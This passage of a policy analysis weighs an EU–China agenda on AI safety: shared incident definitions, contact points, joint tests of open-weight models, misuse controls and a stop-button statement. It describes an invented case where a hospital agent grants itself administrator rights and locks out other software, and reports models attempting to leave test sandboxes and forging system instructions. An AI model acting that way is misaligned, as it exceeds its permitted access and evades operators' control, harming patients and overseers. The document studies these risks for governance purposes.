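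Both sides might accept a two-page glossary that puts their wording side by side for three subjects (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) and leaves out manipulation. Officials would then have to agree only on a description of a serious incident based on its effects. The AI Act's definition would be a good source, since it includes deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes breaches of fundamental rights, which China would probably refuse. If the shared description leaves these out, the EU should record that it still applies the full definition at home.

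### Named contacts and incident notification

Both sides could accept a shared list of contacts, because it would disclose almost no information, benefit both of them, and be unaffected by trade disputes. The list would need at least two European names because the Commission, the EEAS and the member states share the legal responsibility.

China's incident-reporting rules make a government contact more useful. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that rules from 2025 require serious cybersecurity incidents to be reported to the authorities but not to the public. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of an agent, officials in Beijing might know while nobody outside China did.

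China would most likely object that a warning could be used against its own companies. If Beijing told Brussels that a Chinese developer's model had a dangerous fault, the AI Office could open a case and fine the company. Some EU member states would fear that the Commission might reveal what their intelligence services knew, or that China would use the line mainly for denials.

A narrower version would only require each side to acknowledge a message within a few hours. Sending warnings would be voluntary at first. The Commission could hardly promise immunity, but it could promise that its contact desk would not hand Chinese messages to investigators as evidence. Investigators could still demand the same facts from the company. Xiao also proposes including notices of AI vulnerabilities in a US–China mechanism, but these are better left for later because details of unrepaired flaws are sensitive.

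### A hypothetical incident, hour by hour

The following case is invented. A German software company sells hospitals an agent that manages beds and appointments. The company built the agent by retraining a Chinese developer's open-weight model on its own data. Told to clear a backlog, the agent gives itself administrator rights and shuts out other programs that slow it down. Forty hospitals in Germany, Austria and Belgium lose access to patient records. The EU and China have already exchanged contacts at the Commission, the European External Action Service, CNCERT (China's computer emergency team) and the Chinese foreign ministry.

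- Hour 0, 14:00 in Brussels and 21:00 in Beijing: hospital staff see locked screens, switch to paper and send ambulances elsewhere. Most of them assume that criminals have attacked.
- Hour 3: the software company traces the commands to its own agent and disconnects it. So far only the company knows which model is inside. Some hospitals have told nobody yet, because EU cybersecurity law gives them 24 hours to send an early warning to their national authority.
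- Hour 5: emergency teams in the three countries compare notes through their EU network and notice the common supplier. They tell ENISA and the Commission the name of the model. Nobody knows whether the agent malfunctioned or an intruder gave it hidden instructions.
- Hour 7, 04:00 in Beijing: the Commission sends CNCERT the model's name and version, a plain description of what the agent did and a request for the developer's advice. The EEAS tells the foreign ministry that the EU is not accusing anyone at this stage. Neither message contains patient data, the names of hospitals or instructions for repeating the fault.
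- Hour 8: a duty officer at CNCERT confirms receipt.
- Hour 13, 10:00 in Beijing: the developer's engineers recognise the behaviour from their own training runs and know which permission to remove.
- Hour 20: CNCERT passes on the advice, and the foreign ministry says that no Chinese state body was involved. European testers try the remedy on their own copy of the model, find that it works and alert other companies that use the same model.

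The message could stall before it left Europe. German prosecutors might want to keep the facts secret until they knew whether someone had committed a crime. The member states could prevent this delay by agreeing in advance on a few facts that the Commission may always send, such as the model's name and the type of failure.

The duty officer in Beijing might have permission to confirm receipt of a message but not to answer it. An answer could need approval from the Cyberspace Administration and the foreign ministry, and at four in the morning the officer might prefer to wait before seeking it. A joint exercise would show how long getting an answer takes.

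The developer is the third point where a warning could stop. Chinese rules from 2021 forbid passing unpublished software vulnerabilities to foreign organisations, except to the maker of the affected product. It is unclear whether the rules cover a fault in a model. The developer might decide that it could warn the German company but not the Commission, or that it was safest to say nothing. Chinese laboratories have reason for caution. Colville reports that Z.ai removed a public list of vulnerabilities its model had identified and now says it will publish findings through state databases.

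China's duty to report incidents might not help either, because the failure happened on European networks. If the model counted as a systemic risk and the developer followed the Code of Practice, the developer would have two days after learning about the disruption to send its first report to the AI Office, which is longer than the reply took in this example.

Even a perfect reply would not repair every copy because, as TC260 notes, nobody can update an open model everywhere at once. Europeans would have to find the other users themselves. The German company had also ended the immediate danger by hour 3, without help from China. The contacts would bring two modest benefits in this case. A tested remedy would arrive about a day sooner, and a European minister would be less likely to blame Beijing on television that evening.

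### Testing published open-weight models

Both sides have a practical reason to compare tests. Many European companies use Chinese open-weight models, and Chinese officials admit gaps in their own testing. Wang Zhiwei, of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety barriers, as CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported.

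Chinese companies also publish results that Europeans could check. In a paper from late September, Alibaba researchers tested whether models tried to leave a sandbox, a closed test environment, to look for answers. According to Colville, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try, and Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 tried too. The researchers did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. European testers could run the same experiment on any of the models whose weights are public.

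The Chinese side would object if Europeans used the results to argue against open models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers be allowed to publish weights only after demonstrating safety, which Beijing could easily see as a brake on Chinese companies. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from joint work. They think using safety talks to press China to restrict such models would be a mistake.

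Europeans would have the opposite worry, that they were giving Chinese competitors free engineering help. A good test can also show how to get more out of a model, including dangerous skills.

The two sides could start with two models whose weights are published, one Chinese and one from Mistral. Teams on both sides would run the same published test on their own computers and exchange the scores, without sending each other software. If the scores differed, finding out why would teach the teams more about each other's methods than a presentation would. Including Mistral meets Cai's demand for reciprocity. The test should not concern weapons at first.

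### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Both governments want to keep dangerous tools away from criminals and terrorists, and Xiao considers this the clearest opportunity for early US–China cooperation. In Kimmel's small poll, the topics that scored best on combined value and feasibility included biological, chemical and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and misuse by non-state groups.

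At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in London in April 2026, scientists warned that groups with little technical skill could acquire some of a state's hacking abilities within a year. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that the scientists called on governments to act together against cyber and biological misuse.

Cyber misuse is a poor place for Europeans to start. Several member states have accused the Chinese government of hacking them, and some of the hackers they blame work for private contractors. If a European official described a criminal group's methods, the information might reach hackers who use the same methods for the Chinese state. Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. The EU could welcome such a list, but member states would remember how little China's 2015 promises on commercial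 hacking achieved.

Defining terrorism would also be a problem. Beijing has justified mass detention in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism, so European officials could not agree to exchange names or accept China's description of who is an extremist. Chinese officials might object that policing is an internal matter and that Europeans should not be asking about it.

Talks on biology would avoid much of this. The experts could compare how developers remove dangerous material from training data, how a chatbot should respond to a suspicious request and how companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders. They would not discuss particular pathogens or people. The Commission could handle developers' safeguards, while national authorities remained responsible for intelligence and police work.

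### A statement on human control

A joint civilian statement that people must stay in control of AI would repeat what Xi Jinping and António Costa have each already said. The day after TC260 released version 3.0, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also called for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. The statement would not require either side to reveal anything or make concessions on trade.

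It would also add little. European officials could fairly ask why they should use political capital on a sentence both sides already use. China would probably resist any mention of a safe pace of development and ask for references to sovereignty and the UN.

The statement would be more useful if it named a specific practice. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require that people can interrupt such a system with a stop button or similar means. China's version 2.0 recommends "one-click control", and, according to Outlook India, a Chinese policy of May 2026 on AI agents leaves the final decision with the user. Both sides could state that an operator must always be able to stop an AI agent, and that the agent must not be able to disable the means of stopping it. Developers could test for that. The statement should cover only civilian systems, because the EU cannot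 make promises about its members' armed forces.

### How the five items compare

The marks below are judgements about the full version of each item. The last column gives the narrower version.

| Item | Both gain | Little sensitive knowledge | EU legal power | Independent of trade and sanctions | Version that might pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Glossary of three risks and one description of an incident |
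| Contacts and notification | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Contact list with a duty to acknowledge |
| Tests of open-weight models | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | One published test on two published models |
| Criminals and terrorists | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Safeguards in biology |
| Human control | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | A working stop button for civilian agents |

Contacts should come first because they would be useful even if everything else failed. The tests can begin at the same time with different people. If officials started with definitions, they could spend a year on them before exchanging contact details.

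### What the agenda would leave out

Both sides would probably leave chips to the existing export control dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander note that even Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter American controls, thinks safety talks should exclude them. But chips are among the few parts of AI development that outsiders can count, so without discussing them, Europeans would have little independent evidence of how large a model a Chinese laboratory was training.

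The channel could not cover military AI, because military systems are outside the AI Office's authority and CNCERT could not speak for China's military. This is a serious loss, since an AI system that misread a radar signal could cause more harm than any hospital agent. The security and defence consultations between the EEAS and Chinese officials would be a better forum for this risk.

The EU and China have held separate talks on data flows since 2024, and companies care too much about the subject for it to stay narrow. In Beijing Review, Jens Eskelund asks for data security rules that let information move freely for legitimate business. If AI experts took up those rules, they would soon be negotiating about cars and cloud services. But leaving data flows out would make investigations harder. China's Data Security Law requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to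 foreign law enforcement bodies, so a developer might have to send Europeans written summaries instead of the logs of a faulty model.

Binding limits on development would need a negotiating mandate from the member states and a change of policy in Beijing, which is pushing AI into every industry. The idea of limits can be discussed publicly in China. According to Colville, Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, wrote in a Communist Party newspaper in September 2026 that nobody should deploy superintelligent AI until scientists had confirmed that people could control it. This was advice to officials, and no government text is known to have adopted it. Without any limits, the contacts could warn Brussels that a laboratory was about to do something reckless, but nobody on the channel could stop it.

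### Four objections

One objection is that the talks would be empty, and the American experience supports it. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington sent technical experts to the Geneva meeting of May 2024 while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. The EU could reduce that risk by exchanging lists of participants beforehand and postponing any meeting without a Chinese expert who has tested models. It should also check whether CNCERT answered an unannounced test message within the agreed time, and whether both teams ran the test and sent their scores. If none of this had happened after a year, the Commission should let the meetings lapse and keep only the contact list. Officials rarely like to end a dialogue, so the founding text should contain an expiry date.

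Others will fear that the talks would leak dangerous knowledge. Limiting experts to discussing published tests and models would remove much of the risk, and a second specialist could check every message before it is sent. The EU should be stricter about flaws in ordinary software, and should fix its own systems before describing such a flaw to Beijing. China's 2021 rules require companies to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days, and Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this was probably helping Chinese state hackers. Some risk would remain, because an attacker who hears only that a model has a weakness still learns where to look.

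The objection about human rights is harder to answer fully. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. The Cyberspace Administration enforces those rules, and any useful channel would have to involve it. Photographs of officials together could suggest that Europe regards Chinese and European practice as two versions of the same thing.

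The EU can limit the damage by refusing to endorse China's framework as a whole, keeping manipulation and "harmful content" out of the glossary, and checking whether a Chinese institute works on surveillance before inviting it. It can continue to criticise China in the separate human rights dialogue. The contact would still have drawbacks, and people who have suffered from Chinese surveillance may reasonably dislike it. But a warning about a dangerous model protects European patients whatever the sender's record, and Europeans can accept the narrow agenda without approving of anything else.

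European testers can download an open-weight model and repeat the test, so the objection that Europe has no means of verification is largely wrong for such models. It does hold for events inside a Chinese laboratory. Chinese companies disclose some failures. DeepSeek, for example, reported that one of its models tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. But no Chinese technical paper that Colville examined described a model breaking out of a properly configured sandbox or harming an outsider. Such incidents may not have happened, or may not have been published, and Colville warns against treating the papers as a reliable reporting system.

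The agenda contains few promises that Europe would need to verify, because neither side would give up a weapon or slow its research in return for a promise from the other. The main danger would be a false reassurance. In the hospital case, the Europeans could test the remedy within hours but could not confirm the foreign ministry's claim that the state was not involved, so they should keep investigating as they would have without it.
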